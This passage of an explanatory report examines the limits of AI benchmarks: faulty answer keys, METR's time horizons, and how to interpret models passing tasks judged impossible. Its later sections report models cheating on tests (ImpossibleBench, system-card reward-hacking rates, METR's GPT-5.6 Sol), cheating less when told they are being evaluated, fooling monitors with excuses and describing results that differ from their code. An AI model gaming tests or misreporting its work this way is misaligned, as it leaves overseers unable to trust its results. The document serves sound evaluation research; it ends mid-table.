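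Humanity's Last Exam can measure slightly higher capability, because only each question's author has to know the answer. A high score would require the combined knowledge of hundreds of specialists, which no single person has. But if a system understood a subject better than the question's author and they disagreed, the grader would still treat the author's answer as correct, as in Manheim's chess example.

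The designers also chose questions that particular models had just failed, so those models were bound to score low at the start. Some of the failures were due to chance, since a model can fail a question once and pass it on the next attempt. Part of the early improvement could therefore have happened without any gain in ability.

### How a wrong key sets a false ceiling

Wrong answers in an exam's answer key limit scores in the same way as the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If a fraction e of the key's answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 1 − e, and a system can score higher only by remembering or predicting the errors.

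For the questions first collected for GPQA, 74% agreement puts this ceiling at 74% or somewhat higher, since experts can also be wrong about sound questions. The Diamond set must have a much smaller share of wrong answer keys. The top score of 95.45% is 189 of the 198 questions, so at most nine keys can be wrong unless the model made some of the same errors. But the three leading models are about one and a half questions apart, so a few wrong keys could change their order. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

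Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found many more errors:

- Phan and colleagues had experts recheck answers and put the rate of disagreement at 15.4%. For questions on biology, chemistry and health it was about 18%, or 25% under a different way of counting.
- FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, judged about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers wrong or misleading, as The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports. FutureHouse blamed the incentives under which the exam was built.

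An expert who disagrees with an answer may be wrong, so these figures are not quite error rates. If they were, the ceiling would be between 71% and 85%, depending on the subject and the audit.

The most thorough audit is *HLE-Verified*, from the technology company Alibaba. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) passed only 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. They revised another 1,143, but for many of these they corrected only the explanation that accompanies the answer, which doesn't affect scores. They could not determine whether the remaining 689 were valid.

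They then tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
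| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. Since the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones must make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam. A system that answered every question correctly but was marked wrong on all the changed ones would have scored about 74% on the original exam. The true ceiling could be higher, because some corrections only repaired notation and a good reader might have found the expected answer anyway. It could be lower, because the 689 unsettled questions probably contain more errors.

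These scores date from early 2026, when the best of the tested models was still far below any such ceiling. But errors in the answer key already accounted for much of the apparent difference between models on the changed questions. On those questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 12 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 with the original key and less than 3 points behind with the corrected one, while GPT-5.2 moved from third to first among these four models.

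The audit may be circular. Zhai and colleagues had several models attempt each question eight times and used strong disagreement between the models' answers and the key as a warning sign. Human experts made the final decisions, but this procedure is more likely to catch errors that lower models' scores than errors that raise them, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points, about as much as the others, so the audit doesn't seem to have favoured it.

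One correction shows how hard it can be to decide which answer is right. The question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece, and how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than always", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The auditors changed it to "always", which is mathematically correct for identical models. An engineer who has watched such a system run could reasonably defend the original answer, so the fault may lie in the question, which doesn't specify theory or practice.

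The 689 unsettled questions are a bigger obstacle to measuring beyond-human ability. Zhai and colleagues kept them and noted the expertise needed to resolve each one. Many are in physics, engineering and the humanities, where the auditors often could not decide whether an answer was correct. If a system answered these questions better than any available expert, the auditors would have no way to credit it.

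### ARC Prize's case for a ceiling at human level

The ARC Prize Foundation wants its tests to stop at human level. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The foundation calls people "our only proof point of general intelligence" and defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses its tests to measure how far AI still falls short of that, and a game that no human can learn would not help measure that gap.

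Human success also makes a machine's failure easier to interpret. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. People had completed every game under the same conditions, so broken games cannot explain the result. A score of zero does not always mean that the model lacks the necessary ability, however. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, tr87, when it used software that Duke University researchers wrote to help it manage what it had seen. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the software.

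The games are "solvable by humans" in the sense that the testers as a group solved 100% of them. A single member of the public would typically beat fewer than half. In the foundation's published results for the 25 public games, which it made easier than the rest, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried the game r11l beat it, but only two of 14 beat bp35.

The admission rule still places the ceiling well below the best human players. If one person in ten can beat a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers will beat it is about 26%. If one in twenty can, the chance falls to 9%. Most games that only an unusually gifted player could complete would therefore go back to the developer, even if nothing was wrong with them.

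The scoring also limits how much credit a system can get for outperforming people. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful player needed by the number the system needed, then squares the result. A system that takes 100 moves where the player took 10 gets 1% for that level. A system that beats the player gets extra credit only up to 15% greater efficiency, and no game can count for more than 100%. On a level that takes people 20 moves, a system that needs two therefore gets the same credit as one that needs 17.

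The foundation introduced this cap so that one lucky shortcut could not dominate a game's score. The cap suits a test of whether AI has reached human level. Raw move counts would be more useful for measuring capability beyond that level, because they could distinguish a good player from a much better one until both approached the fewest moves the game allows.

### Why the remaining signal is expensive

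Esposito and Zhang set out an economic model of how a fixed benchmark loses value as AI improves. In the model, a system's score s is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, for instance from contamination, and ε is random noise. B is the validity of the benchmark. If B halves, the random error in the scores doubles, so a difference between two models that was twice the typical error becomes no larger than the error itself.

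Validity depends on how well each question separates the leading models. Esposito and Zhang add up the contributions of all the questions:

B = Σ ω · φ(θ − c) · (1 − z)

Here ω is the weight of a question, θ its difficulty and c the ability of the leading models. The function φ is largest when difficulty equals ability and falls on both sides, much like information in the Rasch model. The last factor, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable a question has become, because it is in the training data or because developers have tuned their systems to that kind of question. A question with z = 0.5 whose difficulty equals the models' ability contributes half as much as a fresh one of the same difficulty.

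As c rises, easy questions stop providing useful signal, which comes instead from the hardest questions that models can still sometimes answer. Esposito and Zhang argue that contamination strengthens this effect, since easy questions are more likely to appear word for word in training data. Once models master the hard questions too, designers have to write new ones near the models' new level of ability. The model assumes that the cost of a question rises ever faster with its difficulty. If cost grew with the square of difficulty, for example, doubling the difficulty would quadruple the cost.

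The model has no separate term for a wrong answer key, which is a serious omission given the audits of Humanity's Last Exam. As AI systems master the sound questions, a larger share of their failures comes from faulty ones, so the hardest part of an old benchmark may contain most of its remaining signal and most of its errors. Separating the two takes more expert time, which supports the argument about cost, but the concentration of errors weakens the assumption that the hardest questions are the most informative.

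Esposito and Zhang support their assumption about cost with pay records for more than 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that supplies experts to train and evaluate AI. On average, these professionals earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the most difficult quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

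That shows that harder work pays better, but comparing the top and bottom quarters can't show whether costs accelerate as the work gets harder. The records also cover AI training and evaluation work in general, so they don't give the price of a new benchmark question. As a rough comparison, GPQA's designers paid experts almost $100 an hour, and each question took about two hours of paid work, or roughly $200. Raising hourly pay by 28% would bring that to about $256, while a question that took ten times as long to write and check would cost about $2,000 at the original rate. If costs do rise steeply, working time is likely to matter more than the pay premium in the micro1 data.

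micro1 has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Esposito is its chief economist, and he wrote an earlier paper on the market for expert labour with its chief executive, Ali Ansari (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *No Last Mile*, argue that AI will go on needing such labour). Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding for benchmarks, on the grounds that a private producer bears the full cost but captures only part of the benefit. They also suggest that current pay may be too low for the social value of the work. Both proposals would increase demand for what micro1 sells. Their advice to keep live questions secret while publishing how designers produce and check them does not depend on the pay data, and it would slow contamination whatever a new question costs.

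## METR's time horizon and the limit of human baselines

Leading models have nearly reached the maximum score on the GPQA Diamond exam. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale with no maximum. Once models master one-hour tasks, METR can add ten-hour tasks and still compare new models with old ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced this measure, called the time horizon, in March 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could no longer measure the strongest models reliably because it had too few long tasks, and people had completed only a handful of them.

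### How METR calculates a horizon

The tasks are mostly self-contained pieces of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person finishes a task in two hours, another finishes in eight, and a third gives up, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, and the third person's attempt doesn't count.

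METR then runs each AI model several times on every task and fits a curve to its successes and failures. METR gives the formula as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where P is the probability that the model passes a task of length t, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%. The formula closely resembles the Rasch model, with log h as the model's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. In the Rasch model, however, difficulty comes from the pattern of passes and failures, whereas METR takes it from human working time.

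For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three task lengths. It passes eight attempts at one-hour tasks, five at four-hour tasks and two at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and β = 1 fits these results exactly, so the model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they pass several times faster than people do. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not its chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

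### Tasks that nobody finished

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified removed tasks they considered unfair, but METR can keep a task that none of its contractors completes, because the marking program can still check whether a result is correct. The task then has no successful completion times to average, so a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. METR also uses estimates when nobody has attempted a task, as is often the case with long ones.

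METR released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in early 2026. It increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had measured human times, compared with six of the original 14, so all of the growth came from tasks with estimated lengths.

METR checked such estimates against the times of humans who had completed the same tasks successfully. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at 16 hours could take four hours or 64. In the small example, if the 16-hour tasks really take 64 hours, refitting the curve raises the horizon from four hours to about 5.9, even though the model has passed the same tasks.

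This check has its own selection effect, because it can include only tasks that somebody finished. Estimates for tasks that nobody finished may well be worse, and METR has nothing to compare them with.

The measured times also leave out failed attempts. If five people attempt a task and only the best finishes, in three hours, METR records the same length as for a task that all five finish in three hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28 to 47%.

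Random error has the opposite effect. The longest task lengths in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The two corrections are similar in size, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too high or too low.

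### How the ceiling appeared

The shortage of tasks was already a problem in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models' horizons that year were between one and four hours, where the original suite had just 14 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 helped for a while. Its new tasks cut the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that its time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The other five may have been broken or too hard for it, so there was very little on which a stronger model could do visibly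 better.

Because there were so few hard tasks, the result for Opus 4.6 depended on choices that should hardly matter. When METR tried counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record was strictly better. METR fits a single curve to both short and long tasks, so occasional failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where few tasks constrain it.

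In another variation, METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and the horizon dropped to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the horizon dropped simply because a few tasks can move the result a lot.

METR then estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, along with the notice "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

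A rough calculation shows why the limit is about there. If β = 1 and all 31 long tasks take exactly eight hours, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 67% of them and one with a 32-hour horizon should pass 80%. With 31 tasks, the standard error is about 8.5 percentage points, and the 13-point gap is only about one and a half times that. The test therefore can't reliably distinguish these two models, even though one has twice the horizon of the other. Halving the standard error would require about 124 such tasks.

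The interval for Mythos Preview still supports a lower bound of 8.5 hours, a task length at which the model could probably complete half of the suite's tasks. It is much less useful as an upper bound. Because the interval reaches 55 hours, it can't rule out that the model could do a week's work, say 40 hours. METR (2026) found that its result for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

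### Why METR did not simply add more long tasks

Critics wanted more long tasks, and METR agreed that it needed them. METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original measure had taken people eight hours or less. But METR researchers gave critics two reasons why the supply of long tasks would not keep up.

One reason is cost. They had already spent several researcher-years on an incomplete set of human times, and they expected the difficulty of building and timing tasks to grow exponentially. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled work. At the almost $100 an hour that GPQA's designers paid, that is about $320,000, not counting the cost of writing the tasks or paying people who fail. People also fail more often as tasks get harder, so the same money buys fewer times from successful attempts.

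The other reason is that a long, self-contained task of this kind may not represent real work well. Most work that takes 16 hours or more depends on colleagues, earlier decisions and knowledge of the project that METR's contractors and models don't have.

Cotra adds that long work can often be divided. It makes little sense to split an hour of debugging between several people, because each step depends on the last. But a month-long software project usually has parts that people can do separately, and a project of several years nearly always does. METR already refuses to count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If it applied that rule strictly, very few tasks would count as a year long. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need instead. That would correct for divisible work but make timing even more expensive,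 since METR would have to hire teams.

More long tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, as the critics say, but would not necessarily make the time horizon estimates accurate. Random errors in the estimated task lengths tend to cancel out over many tasks. If METR's researchers consistently guess too high or too low, however, their guesses for new tasks will have the same bias.

### The update of November 2026

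METR went ahead with longer tasks anyway. On 20 November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with some open-ended tasks that call for judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

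Time horizons are now well past the limit of METR's earlier task suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the leading models' horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, that is two and a half times the length at which METR had stopped trusting the earlier suite. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she expected more than 100.

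The precision of "about a work week" depends on the accuracy of the estimated task lengths. If the new estimates are as accurate as METR's old ones, about four in five tasks labelled 40 hours would really take between 10 and 160 hours. A bias shared across the estimates would be more serious. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

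The estimated rate of progress is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This makes sense because if METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratios between them would be unchanged.

Errors that grow with task length would not cancel in this way. Suppose METR's times for one-hour tasks are typical of its contractors, but only the best contractors finish the 16-hour tasks, which would take a typical contractor 32 hours. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to 16 hours would be four doublings, but the true rise would be five, so the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data. Researchers' estimates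 of task times could cause a similar bias if they become increasingly too high or too low as tasks get longer.

The choice of tasks also affects how well time horizons apply to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that automatically scored tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work. Naam extrapolated METR-style horizons from a general index of benchmark scores and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

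Some of that gap must come from real work being messier than test tasks. METR had found that models do worse on messier tasks. But an 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, which test designers remove where they can but which occur in real work. If more than a fifth of employees' requests are impossible as stated, no model can reach 80% at any task length.

### What an estimated hour means

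Even when people have completed a task, the time they took is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human time with difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

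Fithian could find this bend because he had results from many systems to compare with the human times. When the human times are guesses, an odd bend might reflect either the systems or the guesses, and the results alone can't be used to tell which. The results can still be used to rank the systems because, as in the Rasch model, a task that only the strongest systems pass is hard, whatever its estimated human time. METR needs hours mainly to turn the ranking into a quantity that people can picture.

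That conversion still makes sense for work that people could do but haven't, such as a large program that would take one engineer two months. The estimate predicts how long a person would take, so it has a right answer, though it may be wrong by a factor of four. METR could find out how accurate its estimates are by paying people to complete a random sample of its longest tasks. The sample should be random because the tasks that contractors choose and manage to finish are probably the ones whose lengths are easiest to guess.

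If nobody could do a task in any amount of time, no number of hours is the correct label for it. A doctor who cannot see a tumour on a scan, for example, may still not see it after a week of looking. The label for such a task is a convention, and the model's horizon changes with it. Suppose the hardest tasks in the small example, which the model passed in two of ten attempts, are beyond any person. The model's horizon is about 5.9 hours if those tasks are labelled 64 hours, and about 13.5 hours if they are labelled 1,000 hours.

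The two passes are better evidence than either horizon. If skilled people failed a task despite having plenty of time, and a model then completed it without exploiting a fault in the marking, the model did something those people could not. Such a result is possible because METR keeps tasks that nobody finished. The result would be easier to interpret if METR reported it separately instead of converting it into hours.

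## When a model passes a task judged impossible

A model that passes a task nobody could complete may have surpassed human ability, but the pass alone doesn't prove it. There are four possible explanations:

- The model is more capable than the people who attempted or reviewed the task.
- It remembered the answer from its training data.
- It found a loophole, meaning a way to satisfy the marking without doing the work.
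- The people were wrong, and the task was within human ability all along.

The best argument for a solvability filter, which keeps only tasks that people have solved, is that evaluators then rarely have to explain how a model passed a task judged impossible. A human solution shows that the task can be passed legitimately. When a task has no legitimate solution, a model can pass only through memory, a loophole or a lucky guess. If designers kept such tasks and treated each pass as a sign of beyond-human ability, they would give the highest scores to the models that are best at cheating.

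### GPT-5.2 and the 31 tasks

In its 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Most of the tasks that failed the audit had hidden tests that required details the task descriptions didn't state, so greater programming ability is a poor explanation for these passes.

The clearest evidence of memory comes from a task based on the web framework Django. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce it in version 4.1, and OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes. Removing the benchmark's files from the training data would not have prevented this, since release notes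 are ordinary public text about a popular project.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to try different prompts, and a separate AI judge rated how much the answers revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its prompts. Given little more than one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task's description and fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another project verbatim.

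Memory is therefore the most likely explanation for many of the 31 passes, but OpenAI showed it directly for only one. GPT-5.2 may have guessed some conventional names, and some of the tasks may not have been impossible. Reviewers disagree about whether a task is impossible. In OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers and the agent-assisted review reached the same verdict in 74% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

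### Tasks made impossible on purpose

Researchers can measure cheating by building tasks that no model can pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. One task is to write a function that counts certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

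The benchmark has 103 short algorithmic problems and 349 larger tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each in two versions. The "one-off" version replaces one correct expected result in the tests with a wrong one. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct result and adds a wrong one, so the tests contradict each other. Models can read and edit the tests and can resubmit after a failure. Their instructions are to report a faulty test and not to work around it. A model can pass only by breaking these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often models cheat.

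GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Models also cheated more often when the original task was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even taking a shortcut in a large codebase may require understanding it.

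Cheating rates depend heavily on the set-up. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting short problems from 92% to 1%. Letting the model stop and call for a human cut its cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but models did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Newer models show the same sensitivity. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) tested models on programming problems with one faulty test. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In a follow-up experiment, models cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and in 4 of 68 when not told this. Most benchmarks do accept code on that basis. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, even after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

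Anthropic tests its models on its own impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a cheating rate of 37.5% for that model, or 20.0% with a prompt that discourages cheating. The rates for the earlier Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%, respectively.

Impossible tasks need validation too. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues kept an altered test only if both the original fix and the unrepaired code failed it, but a test file that doesn't run also meets that condition. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by preventing it from compiling. A model can't pass such a task even by cheating unless it also repairs the file, so these tasks probably made the original cheating rates too low.

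A model may also recognise an impossible task as a trap and avoid cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task. But if a contradictory test looks more like a trap than a very hard task does, results on impossible tasks will understate how often a model cheats on very hard ones.

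### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

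| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Each of the three treatments can bias the result. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, which METR can't know, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. Even the lowest figure could be too high, because any cheating that METR failed to detect still counts as success.

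The scoring of a few attempts can change a model's horizon. In the small example used earlier, the model had a horizon of four hours and failed eight of its ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. Suppose three of those failures were attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as successes raises the horizon to about ten hours, while excluding them raises it to about 4.7 hours.

METR considers none of its three figures a robust measurement. It instead used other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models.

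### What a surprising pass is worth

How far a surprising pass should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a loophole was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

P(loophole | pass) = P(pass | loophole) × P(loophole) / P(pass)

Suppose reviewers have judged a task impossible, and there is a 10% chance that its marking has a loophole. If there is a loophole, the model passes half the time. If there isn't, it passes 2% of the time, through ability or memory, or because the reviewers were wrong. The overall chance of a pass is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.068, so a pass raises the chance of a loophole from 10% to 0.05 / 0.068, or 74%.

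The last column below adds a second marking method, which accepts 95% of passes on tasks without a loophole but only 5% of passes on tasks with one.

| Chance of a loophole beforehand | After a pass | After a pass that the second method also accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 10% | 74% | 13% |
| 30% | 91% | 36% |

The same pass is therefore much stronger evidence of a loophole on a careless test than on a carefully built one. A starting figure of 10% is plausible, since OpenAI's reviewers named lenient tests as the main fault in 4% to 9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The remaining 26% in the middle row covers memorization and human error as well as superhuman ability.

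A solvability filter changes this calculation. Suppose the model honestly passes 60% of the tasks that people have solved, and cheats on half of the remaining tasks that have a loophole. If 10% of tasks have loopholes, only about 3% of its passes would come from cheating (0.02 / 0.62). Evaluators can tolerate occasional loopholes when most passes are honest, but not when the model rarely passes honestly.

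Capability alone does not predict how often a new model will exploit a loophole. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK institute attributes cheating in its cybersecurity tests largely to how developers train a model.

### Checks that separate the explanations

Some checks require a person to understand the solution, and others only require a trustworthy way to mark the result.

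| Check | What it can expose | Does it work if nobody understands the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh variants of the task | Memory, and shortcuts tied to particular data | Yes, if a program can mark the variants |
| Second, independent marking method | Loopholes in the first method | Yes, if there is an agreed measure of success |
| Impossible version of the same task | Willingness to exploit a loophole | Yes, if the contradiction is plain |
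| Record of what the model opened and changed | Copied answers and tampering | Yes |
| Inspection of the solution | Loopholes and mistaken human judgements | No, unless a program can check each step |
| Fresh review of the task by other people | Mistaken human judgements | Only if they can tell what a correct result would be |

For the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 passed, OpenAI could rename the unstated details in both the reference fixes and the hidden tests. A model that had remembered or guessed the old names would then fail, while one that passed because the details never mattered would still pass. *BAITBENCH* (2026) applies a similar idea to data analysis by planting a shortcut in the public data but not in the held-out data. A model that relied on the shortcut scores much worse on the held-out data.

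*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) uses two scorers. The AI agent can read, and in some settings edit, the first. The second runs where the agent can't reach it and recomputes the result on data the agent has never had. People can check a result this way without understanding how the agent got it, provided they all accept the measure. However, a correct answer recalled from training passes both scorers.

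Records of a model's actions can reveal copying even when the copied solution is too difficult for reviewers to assess. According to The Decoder, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index because some models had taken the correct fix from a project's history. A list of the files a model opened would reveal this copying, but not an answer recalled from training.

Inspection is unreliable even for work that people understand. AI monitors built by Zhong and colleagues caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted a model's excuse that it had kept the wrong behaviour for "backward compatibility". Inspectors also need to read the solution, not just the model's description of it. peralice found that the numbers in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sometimes differed from those in its code.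 Formal proofs are the main kind of solution that people can verify without understanding, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Sometimes people fully understand a solution and still can't tell whether it is a loophole. Anthropic praised Opus 4.5's unexpected answer to the flight-booking task but added that such workarounds could count as cheating in other contexts. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.5* that the model stopped using the workaround once the airline's policy stated that it was meant to block every way of making a change. The original policy didn't specify this, so whether the answer should have passed depended on what the policy's writers had intended.

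## Unsolved questions as tests

Some test designers use questions that nobody has answered yet, so human ability doesn't limit how hard the test can be. The drawback is that these questions have no answer key and, unlike a puzzle built around a known answer, may not have an answer at all.

### UQ's 500 questions

The questions in *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. The researchers started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 of these sites and cut them down to 500 in three stages.

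The first stage used fixed rules: a question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and have enough views and votes to show interest. That left 33,916 questions. In the second stage, GPT-4o tried to answer each question, and another model, o4-mini, assessed both the question and the attempt. A question passed if o4-mini rated it clear, solvable in principle and objectively answerable, gave GPT-4o's answer at most a 40% chance of being right, and gave experts at most a 70% chance of solving it. Human reviewers then chose 500 of the remaining 7,685 questions, relying on Stack Exchange votes for many of the sites.

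The 70% rule removes questions that experts could probably answer, which is the opposite of what a solvability filter does. But o4-mini could also drop a sound question by wrongly judging it unsolvable.

A question can stay unanswered for years without being beyond human ability, because the right specialist may never have seen it. Some of the science fiction questions describe part of a book's plot and ask for the title, which anyone who remembers the book could give. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions may have been solved elsewhere.

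### Screening answers without a key

People can't read every answer from every model, so Nie and colleagues had AI models screen the answers first. In their main screen, a model makes three checks. It works out what question the answer seems to address and compares that with the real question, then looks for errors of fact and logic, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It runs each check three times and rejects the answer if any verdict is negative.

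They tested their screens on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where they could compare the verdicts with the answer key. The best screen gave the right verdict 85.4% of the time, but only about 13% of the answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have been right about 87% of the time. The share of accepted answers that were correct is a more useful measure, and for that screen it was 40%.

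The figure was 31% for the main screen, which ran on OpenAI's o3. The published results imply that this screen passed about 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 answers, first with the exam sample's share of correct answers and then with a lower share.

| | 13% of answers correct | 4% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
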